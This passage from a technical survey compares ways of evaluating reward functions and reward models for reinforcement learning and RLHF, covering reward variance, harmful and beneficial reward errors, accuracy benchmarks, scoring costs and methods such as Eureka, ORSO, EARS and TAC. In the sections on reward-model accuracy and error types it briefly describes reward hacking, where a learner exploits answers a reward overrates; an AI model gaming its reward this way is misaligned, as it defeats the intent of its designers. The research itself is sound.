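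They define reward variance as the variance of R over the learner's answers to a prompt, which equals the average of A(y)². Their main theorem concerns the time that policy-gradient training needs to raise the average of any reward, including the task reward, by a fixed amount. This time is at least of the order of

(average reward variance at the start)^(−1/3)

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the minimum time by a factor of ten. When the variance is low, nearly all likely answers have advantages close to zero, so the policy hardly changes. The proof also shows that the gradient can't grow quickly once training begins. The theorem covers language models that generate one token at a time, but it assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

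A reward model can rank answers perfectly and still give them rewards with almost no variance. Rewards of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 rank three answers in the same order as 0, 0.5 and 1, but if the answers are equally likely, their variance is 2,500 times smaller. Rescaling the rewards would fix this example, but not a reward model that uses most of its range on answers the learner almost never gives.

Razin and colleagues tested this with Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. They used a strong reward model, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for the task reward and trained five candidate reward models on its preferences. These differed in how many of their training comparisons came from the learner's own answers rather than from an existing dataset. A sixth candidate kept ArmoRM's ranking but compressed the differences between rewards. They put all rewards on a common scale. The table leaves out two intermediate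 candidates.

| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy, learner's answers | Accuracy, dataset answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of comparisons from the learner | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 50% from the learner | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| None from the learner | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Perfect ranking, compressed | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Task reward | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Training on the compressed reward raised the task reward much more slowly than training on less accurate candidates did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on a candidate could raise the task reward faster than training on the task reward itself. After one pass, the gain in task reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the learner's answers. The average of variance and overall accuracy correlated most strongly with the gain, at 0.94. This fits the covariance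 formula, which also combines agreement and spread.

The negative correlation for accuracy arises partly because the candidates included one built to be accurate but unhelpful. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship varies with the reward models compared. Accuracy also matters more in longer training, where the task reward levels off sooner under an inaccurate candidate and may fall as the learner finds answers that the candidate overrates, a problem known as reward hacking.

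### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, asked which mistakes in a reward actually slow learning. They start from the same softmax update as the ExpAdaRD derivation. For whole answers, it changes each parameter θ(y), or logit, at the rate

dθ(y)/dt = π(y) · A(y)

An answer's logit rises if its reward is above the learner's current average, and it rises faster if the answer is already common. Shang and colleagues use this to sort errors by their effect:

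- An error is harmful if a bad answer gets a higher reward than the best one, because this can lead to reward hacking. It is also harmful if a common bad answer gets a middling reward, since the learner may settle on it.
- An error is usually benign if the wrong reward is still below the learner's starting average, because the answer won't gain probability. (The exception is when the answer is actually the best one.) An error on a very rare answer is also benign, but the guarantee requires the answer to be exponentially rarer as training gets longer.
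- An error is beneficial if a common but mediocre answer gets a low reward, because this keeps the learner from settling on it.

The last case appears in one of their simulations, which has one best answer, one middling answer and three bad ones. The candidate reward differs from the task reward only on the middling answer.

| | Best answer | Middling answer | Each bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
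| Task reward | 1 | 0.8 | −1 |
| Initial change in logit, task reward | +0.05 | +0.40 | −0.15 |
| Candidate reward | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Initial change in logit, candidate reward | +0.095 | −0.05 | −0.015 |

Under the task reward, the middling answer's logit rises eight times as fast as the best answer's, so the best answer loses probability. As the middling answer's probability approaches 1, the learner's average reward approaches 0.8. The middling answer's advantage is then close to zero and the best answer is too rare to have much effect, so learning stalls. With a learning rate of 0.1, the equations give the middling answer a probability above 99% after 2,000 updates, and the best answer about 0.2%. Under the candidate reward, the best answer reaches a probability of 90% after about 150 updates.

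Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long. If the best answer starts with probability p, training on the task reward takes time at least on the order of p^(−14/13), while training on the candidate takes at most on the order of 1/p. The theorem assumes the answers are unrelated, but in a neural network, raising the probability of one answer also affects similar ones. If the best and middling answers are similar enough, rewarding the middling one can help or even be necessary.

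They found the same kind of stall in Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, when it had to satisfy two formatting rules at once. One pair of rules required the response to start with a verb and each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet. When each rule earned half the reward, the model learned only the easier one. When only fully correct responses earned a reward, it learned both rules in about half of the runs and neither in the rest. Both reward schemes tended to work when the two rules were about equally easy at the start. With some other pairs of unequal difficulty, the model also learned both rules from partial rewards, so a difference in difficulty does not always cause a stall.

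### Estimation error and prediction error

A score can mislead a designer through estimation error or prediction error. Estimation error is the difference between the computed score and its exact value, caused by too few samples, a wrong model or a poor critic. Prediction error occurs when the exact score does not accurately predict how well the learner will do. The previous sections dealt mainly with estimation error.

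The five-answer example has only prediction error, because every probability and reward is known. The exact one-step score is 0.23 for the task reward and −0.0085 for the candidate, even though the policy learns much faster with the candidate. The negative score correctly predicts that the candidate will slightly lower the average task reward at first, but it doesn't account for the stall that the candidate avoids. If a designer estimated these scores from samples, taking more samples would only make the designer more certain of the wrong choice.

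Reward variance fails in the same way, at 0.82 for the task reward and 0.19 for the candidate. Shang and colleagues explain that the task reward's variance starts higher but collapses as the learner concentrates on the middling answer.

Scoring again during training, as ExpAdaRD does, would not fix the problem soon enough. Suppose the middling answer has reached 98%, the best answer has 1% and the three bad answers share the remaining 1%. The task reward still has a positive score (0.00036) and the candidate a negative one (−0.00026). The convergence theorem for ExpAdaRD does not rule this out, because it assumes a learner that switches completely to the highest-reward action in each round.

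### Testing accuracy against training results

Shang and colleagues used their categories to design a harm-aware accuracy. Ordinary accuracy counts a comparison as correct if the preferred answer has the highest reward. The harm-aware version also counts it as correct if every rejected answer scores below the learner's average reward, since those answers should not gain probability. Estimating that average requires sampling answers from the learner. They also tried weighting comparisons by how likely the learner is to give the answers, but this did not help consistently.

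They trained four language models with 13 reward models each and measured the rise in task reward, averaged over three runs. ArmoRM again stood in for the task reward. The table gives the rank correlation between each kind of accuracy and the rise in task reward, calculated from their published results. Regret is the share of the best possible rise that a designer would lose by choosing the most accurate reward model. The last two rows show results with different prompts or a different stand-in.

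| Language model | Correlation, ordinary | Correlation, harm-aware | Regret, ordinary | Regret, harm-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.13 | 0.29 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.12 | about 0.4 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.19 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 3% | 3% |
| Llama 1B, other prompts | −0.27 | −0.15 | 16% | 12% |
| Llama 1B, other stand-in | 0.76 | 0.89 | 5% | 0% |

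The harm-aware version does better in most rows, but with 13 reward models a correlation must be at least about 0.56 to be statistically distinguishable from zero, and no correlation in the first five rows reaches that. For Qwen, the two measures are nearly identical, presumably because an untuned base model gives poor answers, so few of the rejected answers fall below its average.

The high correlations in the last row probably overstate how well accuracy works. In that row, a Skywork reward model stood in for the task reward, and five of the 13 candidates came from the same family. Those five produced the five largest gains, and they would tend to agree with a model from their own family. The row still shows that how good a metric looks depends heavily on what stands in for the task reward.

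The correlations are weak mostly because of prediction error, not estimation error. Each accuracy is estimated from 500 prompts, with a standard error of about 0.017, while the accuracies of the 13 reward models have a standard deviation of 0.026. A standard correction for this noise would raise the larger Llama model's correlation only from 0.13 to about 0.18.

How well accuracy predicts training results also depends on the prompts used to measure it. Accuracy on RewardBench2, a public benchmark, was a weaker predictor than accuracy on the training prompts. The most accurate reward model on that benchmark produced the smallest gain of all 13 when Shang and colleagues used it to train OLMo.

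*R-Align* (2026) also found weak correlations for generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Across three benchmarks, verdict accuracy had correlations of 0.37, 0.38 and 0.22 with performance after RLHF. On one of them, HelpSteer3, a measure that also assessed the reasoning had a correlation of 0.95. Verdict accuracies on HelpSteer3 were all between 73% and 76%, which leaves little variation to predict performance from.

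*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested reward models on individual users' preferences. Its ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.37 with the results of PPO training and 0.26 with those of best-of-N sampling, in which the reward model picks the best of N answers with no training. Two older benchmarks had correlations between 0.03 and 0.14.

Which reward model is better to train with can also depend on when training stops. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a language model learned from 4-billion-parameter reward models, some of which had extra training as judges. Among judges that reasoned before answering, the policy under the specially trained judge peaked at an Elo rating of 803 but had fallen to 501 by step 460, when the policy under the off-the-shelf judge was at 542. A designer who compared the policies at their peaks would choose the specially trained judge,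 but one who compared them at step 460 would choose the off-the-shelf judge. In a separate experiment, the most accurate judge was not the best one to train with.

### Which conclusions hold for every learner

ExpRD, action gaps and STARC all rate a reward without reference to the learner's current policy. Razin and colleagues prove that no such rating can always predict learning speed. Suppose two answers are both excellent, and one reward favours only the first while another favours only the second. A learner that almost never gives the second answer will learn quickly from the first reward and extremely slowly from the second. The reverse is true for a learner that almost never gives the first answer, so any fixed ranking of the two rewards is wrong for one of these learners.

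A measure that doesn't depend on the learner can still rank rewards correctly in a particular case. In the five-answer example, the action gap between the best and second-best answers is 2 under the candidate reward and 0.2 under the task reward, so this measure correctly ranks the candidate higher. ExpRD gives both rewards its maximum score of zero.

Claims about which answers or policies a reward ranks highest hold for every learner. These include the invariance guarantees and STARC's result that the distance between two rewards is zero only if they rank all policies identically. Razin and colleagues also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is optimal for best-of-N sampling whatever the starting policy, because choosing one of N answers depends only on their order. The low correlation in *Personalized RewardBench* does not contradict this proof, because real reward models are not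 perfectly accurate.

Shang and colleagues' results show how much the choice of learner matters in practice. The next table gives the rise in task reward for four of their 13 reward models, with the rank of each rise in parentheses.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Llama 3B | Llama 1B | OLMo 1B | Qwen 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 0.850 | 0.374 (1) | 0.457 (1) | 0.218 (11) | 2.257 (1) |
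| Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B | 0.864 | 0.278 (6) | 0.376 (10) | 0.236 (7) | 2.187 (9) |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 0.778 | 0.329 (2) | 0.403 (3) | 0.275 (2) | 2.011 (12) |
| internlm2-1.8b-reward | 0.828 | 0.220 (13) | −1.945 (13) | 0.281 (1) | −0.969 (13) |

The internlm2 reward model was the best choice for OLMo but made two of the other language models much worse. Its ordinary accuracy is the same for every language model, because that measure does not depend on which one is being trained. Razin and colleagues also found that which of four public reward models worked best depended on the starting model.

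The starting policy affects learning even when the reward stays the same. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the reward variance is p(1 − p), where p is the learner's success rate. This variance is highest when p is 50%. In *Can GRPO Boost Complex Multimodal Table Understanding?* (2025), a model that started at 55.2% accuracy gained 32.4%, while two models with starting accuracies farther from 50% gained 7.3% and 9.4%. Part of this difference may be because a model with a high starting accuracy has less room to improve.

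*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) suggests using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, to predict how much a model will benefit from reinforcement learning. Models with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning also had a higher pass@k afterwards. That would be true even if reinforcement learning helped every model equally, so it does not show that pass@k predicts the gain.

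Results from one learner can still be useful for a similar one. In Shang and colleagues' data, the rankings of the 13 reward models by training result have a correlation of 0.78 between the two Llama models. The smaller Llama model's results therefore predicted the larger one's much better than harm-aware accuracy did, which had a correlation of 0.29. But the learners have to be closely similar, since the correlation between the larger Llama model and OLMo is only 0.13.

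## What scoring costs compared with training a policy

The case for scoring a reward function is that it costs less than training a policy on it. In a small grid with a known transition table this is clearly true, because one round of planning supplies every value. Once the designer has to estimate the values, a sceptic can argue that the saving disappears:

1. The score needs the advantages of a good target policy.
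2. Finding a good policy for the task is itself a training run.
3. Estimating advantages accurately takes many more episodes than learning does.
4. It is therefore cheaper to train on the candidate reward and look at the result.

This is a strong argument against scoring a single candidate when no policy exists yet. It weakens as the number of candidates grows, because the designer estimates the target advantages once and reuses them for every candidate.

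### Does the target policy cost a training run?

ExpRD needs the optimal action values in every state, which is more than a good policy provides. ExpAdaRD can work with a weaker target, and a reward model that scores whole answers needs no target policy, so the first premise is too broad.

The designer may also have a good policy without training a new one, such as a hand-written controller, a planner for a game with known rules, or an agent trained for an earlier version of the task. Recorded demonstrations are less useful because a rollout has to continue after a deliberately wrong action, and a recording can't be continued from that point.

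If training is the only way to get the policy, scoring the whole list takes one successful training run. Training can fail, though. On the line with the key, the agent never learned from the task reward, so someone who could train only on that reward would have no target policy, and extra rollouts would not help.

A designer who already has a good policy may still want to train another learner, such as a student playing an educational game. Trying out a bad reward then wastes the student's time, while scoring it with rollouts takes only computer time.

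### The break-even point in the four-room grid

Suppose the designer has no transition table for the 49-cell grid but has a simulator that accepts any cell and action. Estimating all the target advantages to within 0.5 takes 738 rollouts for each of 196 state-action pairs, or 144,648 in total, by the Hoeffding calculation in the section on rollouts. Devidze and colleagues plot learning curves for ExpRD up to 2¹⁵ = 32,768 episodes. The following totals count each rollout as one episode.

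| Candidates | Train on each one | Score them all | Train a target policy, then score them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,768 | 144,648 | 177,416 |
| 4 | 131,072 | 144,648 | 177,416 |
| 5 | 163,840 | 144,648 | 177,416 |
| 6 | 196,608 | 144,648 | 177,416 |
| 20 | 655,360 | 144,648 | 177,416 |

Scoring the candidates takes less work than training a policy on each one if there are at least five candidates, or at least six if the designer must first train the target policy. But scoring only ranks the candidates, while training on all of them also produces a trained policy. If the designer then trains a policy on the top-ranked candidate, scoring takes less work only with at least six candidates, or at least seven if the designer must also train the target policy.

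The computation needed for scoring stays the same for any number of candidates only if the values under each candidate can be calculated without new simulation. Successor features make this possible for ExpRD. With one feature per state-action pair, the designer can estimate the successor features from the same rollouts by logging which cells each rollout passes through. At ExpRD's five horizons, this gives 5 × 196 × 196 = 192,080 numbers, and scoring another candidate takes only multiplication and addition.

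### What moves the break-even point

The figure of 738 is a worst case, and other assumptions about noise and accuracy give very different totals.

| Requirement | Rollouts per pair | Total rollouts | Scoring is cheaper from candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error below 0.5, if returns have a standard deviation of 1 | 16 | 3,136 | 1 |
| Error below 0.5, worst case, each pair separately | 738 | 144,648 | 5 |
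| Error below 0.5, worst case, all pairs at once | 1,794 | 351,624 | 11 |
| Error below half the gap ten moves from the goal, worst case | 2,165 | 424,340 | 13 |

The first row is probably the most accurate for a good policy in this grid. If so, the third premise is false here, because estimating all the advantages takes less than a tenth of the computation of one training run.

The ExpAdaRD score can take even less computation because it needs only a sample of states. In a task with four actions, one rollout per action in 500 states would take 2,000 rollouts. ExpRD can't reduce its computation this way because of its hinge loss.

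Other assumptions favour training. The learning curves flatten well before 32,768 episodes. If the designer stopped every run at 20,570 episodes, when the task reward reaches the 95% mark, scoring would be more efficient than training only with eight or more candidates.

A designer can save much more training by racing the candidates. In a race, every candidate trains for one episode in turn, and the designer stops when the first agent reaches 95% of the attainable reward. The total number of episodes is the number of candidates times the episodes that the fastest one needs. If the best candidate is the optimised five-subgoal reward, which takes 14,252 episodes on average, scoring takes fewer episodes than the race when there are eleven or more candidates. If the list includes the task reward shaped with the optimal state values, which takes 15 episodes, scoring takes fewer only with more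 than 9,600 candidates. The designer must know the attainable reward to run the race. With a lower stopping mark, the hand-crafted reward could win, even though it never leads to a good policy.

These figures assume one training run per candidate, but the result of a single run depends partly on chance. With five full runs per candidate, training takes 163,840 episodes for the first candidate alone, more than the worst-case total for scoring.

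Scoring also compares better with training when measured in simulator steps instead of episodes. A training episode in the grid lasts up to 50 steps, while a rollout under a good policy usually ends much sooner because the policy heads for the goal. If rollouts average 10 steps, the 144,648 rollouts take 1.4 million steps, compared with 1.6 million for a single training run in which every episode reaches the limit. Rollouts can also all run in parallel, whereas a learner has to finish one update before it collects data for the next.

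The balance between scoring and training can be similar in larger environments. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, by Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), uses simulated walking and running tasks in which one training run takes 1 or 2 million steps and the discount factor is 0.99. At that discount, a rollout must last 459 steps before later rewards count for less than 1% of their undiscounted value. One million steps therefore allow about 2,180 rollouts, enough to compare two actions once in each of 1,090 states. If that many states are enough to rank the candidates, scoring breaks even at about the second candidate, provided a target policy exists. Whether they are enough depends on how large the advantages are relative to the noise, which can't be inferred from the grid. The designer would also have to deal with the product of two occupancies, which is hard to estimate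 in a continuous environment.

### Data that serve every reward

The calculation above relies on a simulator with resets. Without one, the designer has to explore to collect data about every action. The question is then how much more exploration is needed for many rewards than for one.

Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent first explores without any reward and records the transitions. A planner then receives a reward function and computes a policy from the records alone. Leaving out logarithms and the length of the episode, the number of episodes needed to get within ε of the optimal return compares as follows:

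- for one reward known in advance, about |S||A|/ε²
- for every possible reward at once, about |S|²|A|/ε²

They also proved that no method can avoid needing data that grows with the square of the number of states. The extra factor is the number of states, so in a 49-state grid, serving every reward can take on the order of 49 times as much data as a single-reward run in the worst case. For one reward, the data only has to give the right average value of the next state, as in the plug-in approach. To serve all rewards, it must give the right average for every possible set of values, which requires the whole distribution of next states.

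A designer with a fixed list of rewards needs much less data. *Task-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and Singla, 2020) showed that serving N rewards chosen independently of the data takes only a factor of log N more data than serving one. The Hoeffding bound shows why. To make 100 estimates reliable at once, the designer replaces ln(2/0.05) = 3.7 with ln(200/0.05) = 8.3, so 100 candidates need 2.2 times the data of one. This bound does not cover a designer who uses the same data to search for the best reward instead of fixing the list first, because the search can find a reward that scores well because of errors in the estimates.

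The one-step ExpAdaRD score avoids even the logarithmic factor because it needs no long-run values under the candidates. The extra data matter for longer horizons, for ExpRD, and for the invariance constraints.

Both guarantees cover returns from the usual starting states, so values in states that no policy reaches often may stay inaccurate. These errors do little harm to a score weighted by occupancy but could seriously affect ExpRD, which gives every state equal weight.

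The circularity objection is also strongest here. If the data are good enough for every reward, that includes the task reward, so the designer can plan a nearly optimal policy directly. Scoring candidate rewards is then worthwhile only if the reward is meant for another learner.

### Redesigning the reward during training

ExpAdaRD changes the reward as the learner improves, so it has to repeat part of the scoring. In the main experiments, Devidze and colleagues updated the policy every two episodes and the reward every five. Their plots show designed rewards up to episode 200,000.

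| Episodes between reward updates | Optimisation problems in 200,000 episodes |
|---|---|
| 5 | 40,000 |
| 100 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 200 |

By comparison, ExpRD solves a few hundred problems to choose five subgoals in the 49-cell grid and then keeps the reward fixed. The ExpAdaRD problems are concave with linear constraints, so standard software solves them efficiently. If each took a tenth of a second, 40,000 of them would take 67 minutes and 200 would take 20 seconds. Since the longer intervals did not hurt performance, there seems to be little reason to update every five episodes.

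These repetitions need computation but not necessarily more simulation. The target policy's advantages and occupancy stay the same, as do the weights in the invariance constraints. Only the learner's policy and occupancy change, and the learner's training episodes provide data on both.

Scoring requires many more rollouts if the designer re-estimates advantages at each update to keep old errors from affecting every new reward. With 1,000 new rollouts per update, updating every five episodes adds 200 rollouts per training episode, while updating every 1,000 episodes adds only one.

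### How designers choose rewards in practice

The best-known automated methods train a policy on each candidate reward function. In *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), a language model writes a batch of reward functions as code, and the system measures how successfully each trained policy performs the task. The language model then uses these results to write the next batch. With 16 candidates in each of five rounds, one search takes 80 training runs. This was practical because a fast simulator could run thousands of copies of a robot in parallel.

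*ORSO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) still trained a policy for each candidate reward but divided the training time among them. At every step, the algorithm picks one candidate, trains its policy a little further and checks that policy's performance under the task reward. Poor candidates soon stop receiving training time. Zhang, Hong and colleagues reported that this cut computing time by up to a factor of eight compared with earlier approaches.

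ORSO is a more careful version of the race in the grid, and it changes the baseline for scoring. An eightfold saving would move the worst-case break-even point in the grid from the fifth candidate to the 36th. ORSO also needs no target policy or resets, and it measures the learner's actual progress, so it avoids the prediction errors that made some exact scores misleading. It is weak on tasks where every candidate learns slowly, because early results then do little to distinguish the candidates.

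Training a policy still takes a long time when simulation is slow. Kharyal and colleagues compared five ways of learning a reward from human-style feedback on six simulated tasks, running each method five times on each task. At the stated run lengths, the 150 runs took 225 million simulator steps.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) introduces EARS, a method for designing reward functions without training a policy. Language models in the roles of stakeholder and facilitator first agree on a few measurable features. For pandemic policy, these might include the share of people critically ill and the strictness of the lockdown. EARS then makes up pairs of outcomes described by these features, asks which outcome in each pair is preferred, and fits a weight to each feature, all without running the environment.

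The baseline for EARS was a single prompt asking a language model to write the reward, which is roughly Eureka without the training loop. In a simulation of insulin treatment, with a realistic written description of the goals, agreement with the true reward was 0.27 for direct prompting and 0.85 for EARS, where 1 is perfect. With a much more detailed description, the scores were 0.21 and 0.84. Direct prompting did better in one traffic-control setting, and for some rewards both methods scored well.

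EARS needs so little local computing that its fitting steps run on ordinary processors. Language-model queries account for most of the cost. The experiments with known preferences used 1,000 or 2,000 comparisons. When a language model supplied the preferences, it judged each pair three times, so 1,000 comparisons would take 3,000 queries for one reward function. These figures cover only the reward design, and the user still has to train a policy on the reward.

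### Ranking trajectories instead of actions

The agreement figures for EARS come from the trajectory alignment coefficient, or TAC, which Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues proposed in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025). It compares how two reward functions rank a set of trajectories that share a starting state:

TAC = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / (all pairs)

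This is the simple form of Kendall's rank correlation, without ties. Four trajectories make six pairs. If a candidate orders five pairs as the task reward does and reverses one, the TAC is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

The check takes very little compute once the trajectories exist. The designer adds up each candidate's rewards along them and compares the resulting rankings. This requires no target policy, resets or new simulation. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used 500 trajectories, which give 124,750 pairs. They chose TAC because training any policy in their environments took a lot of compute and finding an optimal one was infeasible. One insulin episode, for example, lasts 5,760 steps. They also argue that TAC covers the whole ranking, while training a policy tests only the behaviour that a reward ranks highest.

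The 500 trajectories came from checkpoints of a policy trained on the true reward, so the evaluation itself depended on a training run. Trajectories from an untrained agent don't require one, but they can be useless. If none of them reaches the goal in a sparse-reward task, they all get the same task reward, so there is no ranking to compare.

The experiments with known preferences have another weakness, which may have raised EARS's scores. To label imagined outcomes, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues fitted a version of the true reward to the true reward's ranking of the same 500 trajectories that they later used for the TAC. The insulin results quoted above don't have this problem, because a language model supplied the labels.

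Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe their focus as aligned rewards rather than rewards that can train policies, so they leave open whether a high TAC leads to good training results. Kharyal and colleagues published relevant data. Their method, R4, learns a reward from ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". It picks one trajectory from each rating class and adjusts the reward until the predicted returns follow the order of the ratings. They compared it with an earlier rating-based method, RbRL, and with three methods that learn from pairwise preferences: PEBBLE, SURF and QPA. They report alignment and returns separately, and the next table combines them for the three tasks that have both.

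| Method | Walker: TAC | Walker: return | Cheetah: TAC | Cheetah: return | Humanoid: TAC | Humanoid: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R4 | 0.72 | 737 | 0.60 | 748 | 0.63 | 537 |
| QPA | 0.65 | 627 | 0.81 | 502 | 0.15 | 6 |
| SURF | 0.54 | 367 | 0.84 | 496 | 0.16 | 5 |
| PEBBLE | 0.47 | 246 | 0.88 | 464 | 0.35 | 30 |
| RbRL | 0.26 | 77 | 0.02 | 111 | −0.01 | 5 |

On the walking task, TAC and return rank all five methods in the same order. On the humanoid task, they give the same top two, and the other three methods hardly learned anything. On the cheetah task, both rank RbRL last but rank the other four in opposite orders. The returns of QPA, SURF and PEBBLE are too close to separate with five runs each, but R4's lead is large. Choosing by TAC would have selected PEBBLE, with a return of 464, instead of R4, with 748.

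The cheetah result is weaker evidence against TAC than it looks, because Kharyal and colleagues computed TAC on trajectories met during training. If each method's score came from its own training runs, the methods faced different ranking problems. An agent that learns to run well early produces many similar trajectories, which are harder to rank than a mixture of falls and fast runs. The methods also collected feedback differently, which affects the return as well. A fairer test would score every reward on the same set of trajectories and then train the same learner on each reward.

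Even that test would not detect differences in learning speed. Potential-based shaping doesn't change the order of trajectories with the same starting state, as long as the potential is zero at the end. The TAC between the task reward in the four-room grid and its shaped version is therefore 1, although the agent learns far faster from the shaped one.
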